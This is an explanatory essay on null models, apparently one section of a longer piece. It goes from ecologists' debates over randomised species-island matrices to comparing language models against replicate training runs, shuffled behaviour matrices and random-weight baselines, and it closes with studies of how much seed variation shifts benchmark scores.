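If one bird species has driven another off most of an archipelago, the second is rare because of competition. A null model that fixes the second species' row total, the number of islands it occupies, keeps it equally rare in every randomized matrix. Critics including Diamond and Gilpin argued in the 1980s that Connor and Simberloff had in this way "smuggled" competition into a model that was supposed to leave it out. Robert Colwell and David Winkler called the problem the *Narcissus effect*. Molina and Stone (2019) take it seriously in *Difficulties in benchmarking ecological null models*, and add that a species may also be more common than its relatives simply because it arrived first.

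Fixing the totals in a null model can remove evidence of the effect being tested. Suppose two species could each live on all ten islands of an archipelago, but they exclude each other completely, so every island has exactly one of them. If each species holds five islands and the null model fixes only the row totals, the chance that they share none is 1 in 252, which is strong evidence of avoidance. If one species holds nine islands and the other holds one, the chance is 1 in 10. The exclusion is just as complete, but most of its effect is now in the row totals. Fixing the column totals as well removes the remaining evidence. Every permitted arrangement then has exactly one species on each island, so the two species never meet and the p-value is 1 in both cases.

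Gotelli grants that species interactions may have shaped the totals, but gives two reasons for fixing them anyway. One is that the test still works. In the noise trial, the C-score with both totals fixed detected segregation in a matrix that was nearly half scrambled. This rebuts the charge that fixing the totals makes the test useless, but it doesn't show how much competition the test misses in real communities, because the trial began with a matrix whose arrangement was highly segregated, whereas the arrangement in the nine-to-one example leaves little to detect.

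The other reason is that freeing the row totals leads to false positives. In 1993 Barry Fox and James Brown reported a pattern in the kinds of desert rodents that lived together, using a null model that implicitly treated all species as equally common. The pattern was no longer significant in two later analyses that accounted for how common the species were and how far their ranges extended. That is a good reason to distrust the original result, but by itself it doesn't show that competition was absent, since competition could have affected how widespread the rodents were.

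A similar problem arises with *nestedness*, in which the species at poor sites are a subset of those at richer ones. Ecologists have studied it on islands and in habitat fragments, and *Nestedness in complex networks* (Mariani, Ren and colleagues, 2019) reviews its appearance in systems as different as ecological partnerships and world trade. Wirt Atmar and Bruce Patterson attributed nestedness on islands to species dying out in a regular order, and tested it against fully random placement. Gotelli and Ulrich report that most real matrices are significantly nested by this standard, but only about 10% are when both row and column totals are fixed.

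Gotelli and Ulrich conclude that differences between species and between sites may be enough to explain much of the apparent nestedness. But orderly extinction would also make some species rarer and leave some islands with fewer species, and fixing the totals removes that part of its effect. Neither percentage measures how often extinction was orderly, because the high one includes patterns with other causes and the low one may omit some that extinction produced.

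When forced to choose, Gotelli and Ulrich would rather guard against false positives than false negatives. They see little reason to invoke a biological mechanism when chance can produce the same pattern, and they favour caution because the data usually come from observation rather than controlled experiments. This preference is reasonable for someone deciding whether to announce a new effect, but less suitable when missing a real effect would be the worse mistake.

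Independent measurements are sometimes a better basis for choosing constraints than a general preference. Gotelli and Ulrich suggest estimating how suitable a site is from its area or habitat, and how well a species colonises from its body size or population size. A null model can use these estimates in place of the observed totals. A bird's body size may still reflect competition in the distant past, but it is much less directly tied to the bird's present distribution than the number of islands it lives on.

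### Randomisation and real processes

Joan Roughgarden objected that shuffling a matrix does not describe how species that don't interact would colonise islands and die out on them. Without such a description, it is unclear why the shuffled matrices should represent a world without competition. Gotelli replied that the algorithms with fixed row totals correspond to simple colonisation in which some species are more widespread than others but each settles independently.

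Roughgarden's objection still applies, because species can be segregated even when they settle without regard to one another. Gotelli and Ulrich cite a 2004 simulation by Ulrich of a neutral model, in which all species are equivalent. When individuals could disperse only short distances, the resulting matrices were significantly segregated. Neighbouring sites had similar species because migrants came from nearby, but the shuffling treated every site as separate. A researcher who took the rejection of the null model as evidence that particular species excluded one another would have been wrong.

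James Quinn and Arthur Dunham argued in 1983 that testing ecological causes one at a time may not make sense, because the causes often interact. Suppose a plant survives on 80% of islands when it faces neither drought nor a competitor, on 70% when it faces one of them, and on 10% when it faces both. Competition then lowers survival by 10 percentage points on wet islands and 60 on dry ones, so it has no single effect that a test could measure. Shuffling the wet and dry islands separately partly solves this, but it requires knowing beforehand that drought matters, and accounting for each additional cause leaves fewer islands in each group.

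Diamond and Gilpin also complained of *dilution*. Most species in an archipelago don't compete with most others, so a few pairs that really exclude each other may have little effect on an average over all pairs. Testing each pair separately avoids this but produces false positives. Gotelli and Ulrich calculate that 50 species form 1,225 pairs, of which about 12 would appear significant at the 1% level by chance. With 500 species, about 1,248 would. Researchers can set a stricter threshold, but they will then miss more real exclusions. They can also test only pairs that they have independent reason to think compete.

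### The dispute over benchmarks

Gotelli's trials on artificial matrices became a standard way to choose a null model. Gotelli and Ulrich defend the approach, arguing that nobody knows how much structure a real matrix contains, so only artificial data can show whether a test gives the right answer. But they accept that the result depends on how the artificial matrices are made.

Molina and Stone think this dependence defeats the purpose. By definition, a test with a 5% threshold rejects 5% of the matrices that its own null model generates. If it rejects far more of some other set of random matrices, it has correctly detected that a different process made them. On this view, the 70% rejection rate for SIM3 measures how easily the test can distinguish SIM3's random matrices from those that Gotelli made by other methods, and is not an error rate.

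Their main argument is that the procedure is circular. They direct it mostly at a 2010 extension of Gotelli's work, which compared 84 combinations of null model and index using random matrices from another algorithm. If ecologists have good reason to think this algorithm best describes a community without interactions, they should use it as their null model. If they don't, it should be compared with the other candidates. It would then have the expected rejection rate on every index, because it would be tested on matrices it had generated.

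The criticism also applies to Gotelli's original trial. Three of the four methods for making random matrices kept the row totals fixed, which gave an advantage to the algorithms that did the same. SIM1 should have rejected only about 10% of the matrices made by scattering occurrences over the whole table, so most of its rejections must have come from the other three methods.

This doesn't make SIM1 a good null model for finches. Species differ in how widespread they are for many reasons, including diet and the ability to cross water, and a model that ignores these differences will usually fail to fit the data whether or not species compete. That argument comes from knowledge of birds, and the trial quantifies what happens if it is right but can't show that it is right.

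Molina and Stone also warn that choosing tests for a low rejection rate can favour insensitive ones. A likely example from Gotelli's results is the number of species combinations, which had the lowest average rejection rate of the four indices (15%) and was among the quickest to stop detecting a real pattern when noise was added.

Molina and Stone recommend choosing constraints from knowledge of the particular community, rather than from a general ranking, and then checking how robust the test is. For instance, a researcher who fixes the row totals could let them vary by as much as the sampling error in the field data and see whether the false positive rate stays close to 5%. Gotelli had also written that no null model suits every purpose. The remaining disagreement is about how far a trial on artificial data can guide the choice.

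### From co-occurrence to interaction

Even with suitable constraints, a high C-score is easy to misread. An island with *T* species is shared by *T*(*T* − 1)/2 pairs of species. The sum over all islands is the total amount of sharing, which depends only on the column totals. So when a null model fixes the column totals, every random matrix has the same total sharing as the real one. The C-score can differ only because that sharing is distributed differently among the pairs.

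In the segregated matrix of four species on four islands, species A and B share two islands, C and D share two, and the other four pairs share none. In a less segregated matrix, four pairs share one island each. The number of shared islands, added up over all pairs, is four in both. If some species avoid each other, others must share more, since every island must still be filled.

This affects how to interpret the survey of 96 communities, where the average pair of species shared as many sites in the real matrices as in the random ones. The high C-scores show that some pairs met less often than chance predicts, while others met more often. Ulrich and Gotelli (2013), in *Pattern detection in null model analysis*, found that the rows and columns of any matrix with segregated pairs can be reordered to highlight aggregated pairs. They concluded that this casts doubt on earlier claims of community-wide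 segregation that relied on the C-score with both totals fixed. They suggest breaking the overall pattern down into individual pairs of species or sites.

Real matrices often fit several descriptions at once. Of the 435 that Gotelli and Ulrich screened, seven tested as segregated, aggregated and nested, and also showed turnover, the replacement of some species by others from site to site. Forty were significantly nested by one index and significantly the opposite of nested by another. A significant result on one of these indices is therefore weak support for a theory that predicts only that a community will be nested.

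Two plants that don't compete directly may still seldom grow together, because each depends on a different species or because a third species excludes one of them wherever the other does well. A test that compares only two species at a time cannot distinguish these cases from direct competition. Field experiments that remove one species and follow the other can, but they rarely cover a whole archipelago.

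Random data can also show a significant pattern when sites are not independent. Gotelli and Ulrich generated a random matrix of 20 species at five sites, whose C-score was not significant. They then placed five copies of the matrix side by side and tested the result as if it had 25 sites. The C-score was now highly significant (p < 0.001), although the copies added no information. Adjacent survey plots and successive checkpoints of one training run may resemble such copies.

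### What a test result supports

For the finches, rejecting SIM1 shows little more than that some species are more widespread than others or that some islands have more species, which is already clear from the totals. Rejecting SIM9 is more informative because it shows that the totals alone do not explain which finches live together. Competition then becomes a more plausible explanation, as do differences in habitat and in where each species first arose.

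The size of the data's departure from the null model matters as well as the p-value. Gotelli and Ulrich point out that with a very large matrix, a test will reject any null model that did not generate the data. No shuffling algorithm generated a real community, so with enough sites rejection is close to certain, even if the departure is too small to matter.

Failure to reject the null model is evidence against competition only to the extent that the test could have detected competition. If the null model keeps each species' total fixed, the test cannot detect competition whose only effect was to make one species rare.

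The ants are a weak test for a simpler reason. Most species turned up in only one of the 25 traps, and two such species would land in different traps 96% of the time by chance. The most common species turned up in five traps. Even two species that common would share no trap in 29% of random arrangements, so no single pair could have provided clear evidence of avoidance, however strongly the two competed.

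## Which randomised ensembles a trained model can be compared with

Replicate training runs keep every mechanism and vary only the random parts of training, whereas an ecologist's null model removes a mechanism, such as competition between birds.

Suppose a model flatters users on 30% of test prompts, and nineteen replicates of its recipe do so on 26% to 33%. The original model is well inside that range, so its p-value is high. This shows only that the run is typical of its recipe. The flattery still needs explaining, and the match suggests looking for a cause in the recipe rather than the seed. In ecology, by contrast, a match with shuffled matrices weakens the case for the suspected mechanism.

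If the replicates had flattered users on only 3% to 8% of prompts, the original would be atypical. The developer should then look for something peculiar to that run, such as an unlucky seed or a corrupted batch of data.

A set of replicates therefore tests the null hypothesis that this run is typical of its recipe, not the hypothesis that the behaviour has no cause. In *Neutral Evolution*, a paper on how languages change, Blythe (2011) argues that rejecting a null model is informative only if the model is closely tied to a specific hypothesis. Replicates are a null model for a peculiarity of one run, but not for the effect of a data set or a reward, because that effect is present in every replicate.

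A search found no published work that combines ecology's null models with replicate training runs, so the correspondence drawn below is a proposal, not an established method. The closest work found was *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026). It compares the wiring diagram of a nervous system with randomised networks in simulated evolution, using 20 seeds in each of two environments. In one environment, the real wiring had lower fitness than one type of randomised network, by a median of 0.62 in the first ten seeds and 0.30 in the next ten. Null models are also used outside ecology without replicate runs, for instance in the work on nestedness that Mariani and colleagues review.

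### Four comparison ensembles

A *comparison ensemble* is the set of randomised data sets or replicate runs that a researcher judges an observation against. In machine learning, "ensemble" more often means a group of models that vote on an answer. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) includes voting ensembles among the safe uses of random seeds, along with retraining a model with different seeds to measure its sensitivity to the seed, but only the retraining gives a comparison ensemble.

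| Ensemble | What stays the same | What changes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicates of the same recipe | Everything the developer chose | Seed and hardware effects | Is this run typical of its recipe? |
| Replicates of a control recipe | Everything the developer chose except the suspected cause | The suspected cause, plus seed and hardware effects | Would the behaviour be as strong without the suspected cause? |
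| Shuffles of a behaviour matrix | Chosen row and column totals | Which model fails which prompt | Do certain models share more failures than the totals explain? |
| Untrained or label-shuffled networks | Architecture and method of measurement | The learned weights, or the link between inputs and labels | Would the method report the same thing if the network had learned nothing relevant? |

The starting point of same-recipe replicates determines which chance effects vary between them. Ten fine-tuning runs from one base model, for example, all inherit the chance effects of that model's pretraining. Comparing them can show whether one run is typical of fine-tuning that base model, but another base model trained with the same recipe might have given a different range of results.

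Replicates of a control recipe are the closest equivalent of an ecological null model, because they leave out the mechanism under test. For OpenAI's goblins, they would be several runs of the same training without the "Nerdy" reward. They also avoid Joan Roughgarden's objection that a shuffled matrix corresponds to no real history, since every control run is a real training history. The developer must still choose how to build the control, much as an ecologist chooses constraints. A data set can be removed outright, which shortens the training, or replaced with other text, and the two control recipes may produce different results.

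Shuffling a behaviour matrix requires no training, so it suits outsiders who can query a few finished models but cannot train more. Untrained networks also take little compute to produce. Comparing a trained model with them mostly tests the measurement method, and researchers have used them more to study networks' internals than their behaviour.

The same formula gives a p-value for an ensemble of any of these kinds, provided the observation would be interchangeable with the ensemble's members if the null hypothesis were true. If *B* is the number of members and *k* of them are at least as extreme as the observation, then

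p = (1 + *k*)/(*B* + 1).

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes this test for explanations of neural networks. The test is valid for any ensemble size *B*, but *p* can't be smaller than 1/(*B* + 1). That minimum is about one in a million for a million shuffles of a small table, which a computer can easily make, 0.0099 for a hundred untrained networks, and 1/6 for five control runs. The ensemble that provides the most evidence about causes usually has the fewest members, and therefore the highest minimum p-value.

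### A behaviour matrix worked by hand

A *behaviour matrix* has one row per model and one column per prompt, and records what each model did. In the matrix below, 1 means the model failed, for example by inventing a citation, and 0 means it didn't.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Prompt 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
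| B1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Models A1 and A2 were fine-tuned from the same pretraining run, and B1 and B2 from another. All four have the same failure rate, but each failed exactly the same prompts as its partner, which suggests that models from one pretraining run share weaknesses.

The simplest null model keeps each model's total of three failures and places them at random. There are 20 ways to choose three prompts out of six, so A2 has a 1/20 chance of matching A1, and B2 has the same chance of matching B1. The two matches are independent, so the chance of both is 1/20 × 1/20, or 1 in 400.

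This null model treats all prompts as equally hard, which looks wrong because every model failed prompt 5 and none failed prompt 6. Models that have nothing in common would still agree on a very hard prompt and a very easy one. Ignoring prompt difficulty carries the same risk of false positives as ignoring how common each species is.

A stricter null model also keeps the number of models that failed each prompt. Prompt 5 then has four failures in every permitted matrix and prompt 6 has none, so only the other four prompts can vary. They form a table of four models and four prompts with two failures in every row and column. This is the same problem as the four species on four islands and has the same 90 solutions, which can be counted as follows.

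A1 can fail any two of the four prompts, which gives 6 choices. Suppose it fails prompts 1 and 2. There are three cases for A2:

- If A2 fails the same two prompts, B1 and B2 must both fail prompts 3 and 4. This gives 1 matrix.
- If A2 fails prompts 3 and 4, every prompt needs one more failure. B1 can fail any two prompts and B2 must fail the others, which gives 6 matrices.
- If A2 fails one of A1's prompts and one other, there are 4 ways to choose them. Each leaves one prompt that both B1 and B2 must fail and two that they must divide between them, which they can do in 2 ways. This gives 8 matrices.

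The total is 15 for each choice of A1's failures, or 6 × 15 = 90 in all. Both pairs match only in the first case, which occurs once for each of A1's 6 choices, so the chance of the observed match is 6/90, or about 0.067.

The match is now about 27 times as likely as under the simpler null model, and it is no longer significant at the conventional 0.05 level. Part of the increase comes from setting aside prompts 5 and 6. Placing two failures at random among the other four prompts would give a probability of 1/6 × 1/6, or 1 in 36. The rest comes from fixing the totals of those four prompts, which makes the two matches dependent. Once A1 and A2 match, there is only one way to fill in B1 and B2, so their match adds no evidence.

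For the species, 18 of the 90 arrangements were as segregated as the real one, because any two species could have formed a pair. Here, only 6 of the 90 count, because the pretraining runs fixed the pairs in advance. A researcher who noticed the matching rows first and then looked for something that A1 and A2 had in common should use 18/90, or 0.20.

There is a good argument for fixing both sets of totals. Psychologists use the Rasch model to analyse tests in which each person gets each question right or wrong. Adapted to failures, it gives each model *i* a general tendency to fail, *θ*ᵢ, and each prompt *j* a general difficulty, *β*ⱼ. The odds of a failure, meaning the chance of failing divided by the chance of not failing, are exp(*θ*ᵢ + *β*ⱼ). If the answers are otherwise independent, multiplying over all the cells makes the probability of a whole table proportional to

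exp(Σ *θ*ᵢ*r*ᵢ + Σ *β*ⱼ*c*ⱼ),

where *r*ᵢ is the number of prompts that model *i* failed and *c*ⱼ is the number of models that failed prompt *j*. The formula contains only the totals. All tables with the same totals are therefore equally likely whatever the values of *θ* and *β*, a property that *The Snake Algorithm* (2026) notes in proposing a new way to sample such tables.

So this shuffle tests the hypothesis that some models fail more often and some prompts are harder, but no model is especially prone to fail on particular prompts.

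Real behaviour matrices are too large for anyone to count by hand the possible tables with the same row and column totals. OEIS's *A001499*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, lists 2,040 five-by-five tables with two 1s in every row and column, and 67,950 six-by-six tables. For data on 13 species of Darwin's finches on 17 islands, *Exact sampling and counting for fixed-margin matrices* (2013) gives 67,149,106,137,567,626 possible tables with the observed totals. The paper's method can draw from these tables with exactly equal probability, at 0.16 milliseconds per table, which avoids the biases of careless swapping.

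### What the matrix cannot show about cause

Even a much smaller p-value would show only that the pairs share failures beyond what the totals explain. It would not say why.

The match may come from the choice of prompts. Suppose prompts 1 and 2 are two wordings of one question, prompts 3 and 4 are two wordings of another, and every model treats both wordings alike. Only 6 of the 90 tables are then possible, one for each choice of the two models that fail the first question. The pairs match in 2 of these 6, so the chance of a match is 1/3. Near-copies among the prompts exaggerate the evidence, just as the copied sites that Gotelli and Ulrich placed side by side did.

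If the match is real, the matrix doesn't show what caused it. A1 and A2 share a set of initial weights and an order of training data. If the A and B runs followed the same recipe, those random choices are likely causes. But if the A run had also trained on an extra collection of legal documents, the documents might be responsible, and the matrix would look the same. Training several replicates with the documents and several without them could separate the two explanations, but giving these four models more prompts could not.

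All four models fail on prompt 5. A shared failure is the best candidate for an effect of the recipe, but every permitted matrix includes it, so it cannot change the test's result. This is the Narcissus effect again, with a shared failure in place of a rare species. The prompt may be hard for any language model, or a flaw in the shared training data may have made it hard for these four. Telling these explanations apart would require models trained without the suspected flaw.

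Outsiders may not know which models share a pretraining run, but Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) show in *Independence Tests for Language Models* how to test this from the weights, using an ensemble that requires no retraining. Renumbering the units inside a layer, along with their connections, leaves a network's output unchanged, and standard training methods are equally likely to produce any numbering. Renumbered copies of a model can therefore serve as the ensemble. If two models started from independent random weights, the original version of one should match the other no better than its renumbered copies do. Among 210 pairs drawn from 21 models with the same architecture, the tests identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, starting from its parent's weights.

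In this test, Zhu and colleagues treat two models with different initial weights as independent, even if they trained on the same data. Replicates of one recipe therefore count as independent, although they may share most of their behaviour.

### Untrained and label-shuffled networks

Comparisons with random networks became prominent in interpretability research because some methods gave convincing explanations of networks that had learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) examined methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a network's decision. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the highlighting changed. It did for the simplest method, which measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel. The maps from Guided Backpropagation,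 a widely used alternative, hardly changed and resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no learning.

Some methods gave intermediate results. Their maps still showed a bird's outline after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the signs that marked pixels as evidence for or against the answer were already scrambled. Someone judging the maps by eye could easily have missed the difference.

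Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training labels but did no better than guessing on new images. Unlike an untrained network, a label-shuffled network has learned something, but it can't have learned any real relation between images and labels. It is more like an ecological null model because it keeps the training process and removes one feature of the data. However, shuffling the labels can also change the course of training in other ways.

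With language models, the choice of what to keep while randomising has turned out to matter, as it does in ecology. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal activity into many separate features, each active only occasionally. A common score for these features measures how well a language model can use a written description of a feature to recognise where it is active. The study compared trained Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, with several alternatives:

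- the same networks as they stood before any training;
- networks with random weights that kept the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
- networks randomised in the same way except for the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token;
- trained networks that received fresh random noise in place of the embeddings.

In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones, especially in the larger models. Only the networks that were given noise scored close to chance. Random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights also gave results closer to the trained model's than the starting weights did, perhaps because training changes the overall size of the weights. A researcher who used only the starting weights for comparison might therefore attribute to learning an effect that comes just from their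 size.

Heap and colleagues do not conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing real. When they measured how many different tokens activated each feature, they found that features in the random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, while those in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. The usual score missed this difference, much as the count of perfect checkerboards missed the segregation of the West Indian finches.

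Researchers can randomise the tool instead of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze parts of the autoencoder at or near random values and trained the rest. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. This comparison tests whether a score reflects what the autoencoder has learned, whereas randomising the network's weights tests whether the score reflects what the network has learned.

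*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how much the choice of baseline can change a conclusion. In one experiment, simple classifiers predicted whether a film review was positive from the internal activity of the language model BERT. They did much better than guessing at every layer, but no layer gave significantly better results than 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Words such as "awful" reveal a good deal about a review's sentiment by themselves, and a random network preserves much of that information. Both comparisons are correct, but only the one with random copies is evidence about what BERT gained from training.

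An untrained language model is usually too weak a baseline for studying behaviour. It produces random tokens, so almost any habit of a trained model would look significant, and the comparison would show only that training had an effect. Baselines known to lack the behaviour are more useful for checking the measurement itself. If an AI grader labels a model's answers as evasive, running it on answers known to be direct will show how often it applies that label by mistake.

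### Where the analogy with ecology fails

The biggest difference from ecology is that developers can rerun training. Ecologists' dispute over competition hidden in the row totals lasted so long partly because nobody could produce the same islands without competition and count the birds. A developer who suspects that a reward has raised all the totals can train without it and compare the totals directly. When such runs are practical, they are better evidence about the cause than any shuffle of finished models.

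Developers can rarely afford replicate training runs of the largest models, which puts them closer to the ecologists' position. Developers can still rerun a later, cheaper stage of training or use a smaller model, much as ecologists remove a species from a few small plots. In either case, they have to argue that the result carries over to the full system.

The rows of the two kinds of table also differ in that one bird species can drive another off an island, whereas a failure by A1 does nothing to stop B1 from failing. A segregated behaviour matrix therefore points to different training, different accidents or different ancestry, not to competition between models. A model can influence another that trains on its output, but this tends to make the two more alike.

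An archipelago also has a fixed set of islands, whereas a researcher can write any number of prompts. Suppose someone adds four easy prompts to the worked example and all four models pass them. If only the models' totals are fixed, there are now 120 ways to place each model's three failures among the ten prompts, and the chance of both matches drops from 1 in 400 to 1 in 14,400. The evidence looks 36 times as strong, although the new prompts add no information about the models. If the prompt totals are fixed as well, the chance stays at 6 in 90.

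Finally, a 1 in an ecologist's table records that a species lives on an island, which is a fact even if surveys sometimes get it wrong, but a language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. If A1 fails prompt 1 half the time, a single answer is equally likely to put a 1 or a 0 in the cell, so A1 and A2 could differ there even if their weights were identical.

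## How much models differ when only the seed changes

Replicate runs can have nearly the same average score and still disagree on a third of the individual questions. On an unusual test, some runs may succeed while others fail completely. The amount of variation between runs depends on the measure, the length of training and how closely the test resembles the training data, so no single figure describes it.

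### Similar scores, different answers

Van der Wal and colleagues compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each new seed changed the initial weights and the make-up of the training batches. Within each size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds, apart from two runs of the largest model.

The study also measured *item-level agreement*, which is how far two models give the same answer to the same individual questions. The raw percentage of matching answers overstates this, because two models that guess at random on four-option questions will match a quarter of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for such matches:

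*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the proportion of questions on which the models agree, and *p*ₑ is the proportion on which they would agree if each kept its actual rate of picking each option but chose independently of the other. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

At the end of training, kappa between replicates was about 0.5. If both models pick each of four options equally often, chance agreement (*p*ₑ) is 0.25, and a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer on 62.5% of the questions and different answers on the other 37.5%, even if their scores are equal.

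Kappa's correction is a rather weak null model because it holds fixed how often each model picks each option, but not how often each model is right. Suppose two models each answer 60% of equally hard questions correctly and otherwise choose at random among the three wrong options. They will agree on 0.6² + 0.4²/3, or 41%, of the questions, which gives a kappa of 0.22. A kappa above zero may therefore show only that both models score above chance.

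Agreement between the models peaked early, at a kappa of about 0.7 near step 1,000, when accuracy was only starting to improve. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models were all choosing the same wrong answers at that point. By step 10,000 kappa had fallen to about 0.5, and it stayed there while each model's answers moved steadily closer to its own final ones.

### How runs diverge during training

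Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, studied the same collection of models but compared the probabilities they gave to every possible next token. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(*s*) log(*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*)),

where *p*(*s*) and *q*(*s*) are the probabilities that the two models give to token *s*. It is zero when the models give identical probabilities. If one model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 and the other gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51 (using natural logarithms).

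Averaged over pairs of seeds and 4,662 tokens of text, the divergence went through four phases.

| Training steps | What the models were doing | Difference between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Giving all tokens similar probabilities | Hardly changed |
| 16 to 256 | Learning how common each token is | Fell sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | Starting to use the preceding text | Rose sharply |
| After 2,000 | Making better use of longer contexts | Fell slowly in larger models, hardly at all in the smallest |

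The models' predictions kept improving in the third phase, even as the runs became less alike. This can happen if the models learn different things first. Suppose one model learns to complete dates and another learns to complete names. Both predict text better than before, but they differ on dates and names.

Runs of larger models became similar again faster, while runs of the smallest models ended training about as different as they had started. Runs agreed well on common tokens and on function words such as "the", but much less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they differed more at the end of training than before it began. A habit like overusing "goblin" involves the kind of word on which these small models differed most.

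Fehlauer and colleagues used only five of the ten seeds, including seed 3, which is an outlier among the 410-million-weight models. Their results may therefore exaggerate the usual difference between seeds at that size.

Runs can also pass through similar stages but end up with different predictions. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* tracked the loss on a million individual tokens in five pretraining runs. The loss on a token often rose or fell suddenly, and these changes were surprisingly consistent across runs.

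### Benchmark scores in larger models

*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compares ten models with 7 billion weights, each trained on 210 billion tokens, with only the initial weights changed between runs. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.21 percentage points on HellaSwag, which has about 10,000 questions on choosing plausible continuations, and 2.15 points on COPA, which has only 100 questions on cause and effect.

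In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) reports that scores varied by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, and by up to 9 points on FDA, which tests extracting facts from documents. The models had 1.3 billion weights and were trained on 100 billion tokens. Scores varied by similar amounts when the data order stayed fixed and only the initial weights changed. Allen-Zhu warns that at this scale a 2% gain from a new architecture is often due to chance. The 4- and 9-point figures are maximum differences, so they should exceed Madaan and colleagues' standard deviations even if the models were equally variable.

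An average over many tests can vary much less between seeds than the individual tests do. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether it helps to train a model on strings of artificial symbols before ordinary text. Without this step, three seeds of a model with 3 billion weights had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, but their scores on BLiMP, a test of grammar, varied by 1.6 points. Adding the step raised the average by 1.7 to 1.9 points in every seed, while its effect on BLiMP ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. One seed would have been enough to detect the overall gain, but not to tell whether grammar got better or worse.

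The usual margin of error on a test score estimates how much the score would change with a different sample of questions. It doesn't include variation between training runs. For the 1,000-question test in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, that margin was 3.4 points either way, and the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large.

Madaan and colleagues report the opposite, that the standard deviation between seeds was generally well below the 95% margin of error. But that margin is 1.96 standard errors on each side, so a fair comparison divides it by 1.96. The standard deviation between seeds is then larger than the standard error on some benchmarks.

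| Benchmark | Questions | Standard deviation between seeds | Standard error from the choice of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| COPA | 100 | 2.15 | 4.23 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 0.87 | 0.55 |

### Luck on a finite test set

When a model trained with one seed scores higher than a model trained with another, it may be better overall, or it may have been lucky with the particular examples in the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) argues that for ordinary image classifiers, nearly all of the difference in scores is due to luck.

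Jordan trained a small network 60,000 times at each of several training lengths on CIFAR-10, a collection of images in ten categories. After 64 passes through the data, accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. The best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart, enough to make some seeds look clearly better than others.

Jordan then divided the 10,000 test images into two halves. If some seeds produced better models, the models that did well on one half should also have done well on the other. But the quarter of runs that scored highest on one half beat the average on the other by only 0.02 points.

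This is because errors on different images were almost independent. For example, 36.2% of runs classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were fully independent, 22.0% of runs (0.362 × 0.607) would get both right. The actual figure was 21.8%.

If this holds for all *n* test images, the variance of the error rate across runs is

(1/*n*²) Σ *ε*ᵢ(1 − *ε*ᵢ),

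where *ε*ᵢ is the proportion of runs that get image *i* wrong. The formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed one was 0.149. Only the excess reflects real differences in how well the models would do on an unlimited supply of similar images. Because variances add, the size of those differences is about √(0.149² − 0.145²), or 0.03 points. Choosing the best of many seeds by test score would therefore gain almost nothing.

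This depends on training for long enough. After only four passes, the observed standard deviation was 0.56 points, but the formula predicts 0.22. The real differences between those models had a standard deviation of about 0.52 points.

Jordan's result also doesn't mean that fully trained runs behave alike. Many images, including the two in the example, came out differently from run to run. The accuracies were steady because gains and losses on thousands of images nearly cancelled out, which can't happen when someone cares about only one prompt.

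The formula also helps to interpret the 7-billion-weight models. If errors on different questions are independent, the standard deviation between seeds cannot be larger than the standard error from the choice of questions. It is smaller when some questions are easy for every run and others are hard for every run. HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge and COPA fit this pattern, but MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard do not, which suggests that on those tests a run's errors tended to rise or fall together. (With only ten runs, the estimates are rough.)

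Differences in MMLU score between runs may reflect a preference for certain answer letters rather than differences in knowledge. The models scored 25.9% on questions with four options, close to the 25% expected from guessing. If the correct answers are not spread evenly over the letters A to D, a run that happens to favour one letter will gain or lose points on many questions at once.

### Models that match on ordinary tests and differ elsewhere

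*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many different models that do equally well on new data of the kind used in training. These models may behave differently on other data, and an arbitrary choice such as the seed can determine which one the developer gets.

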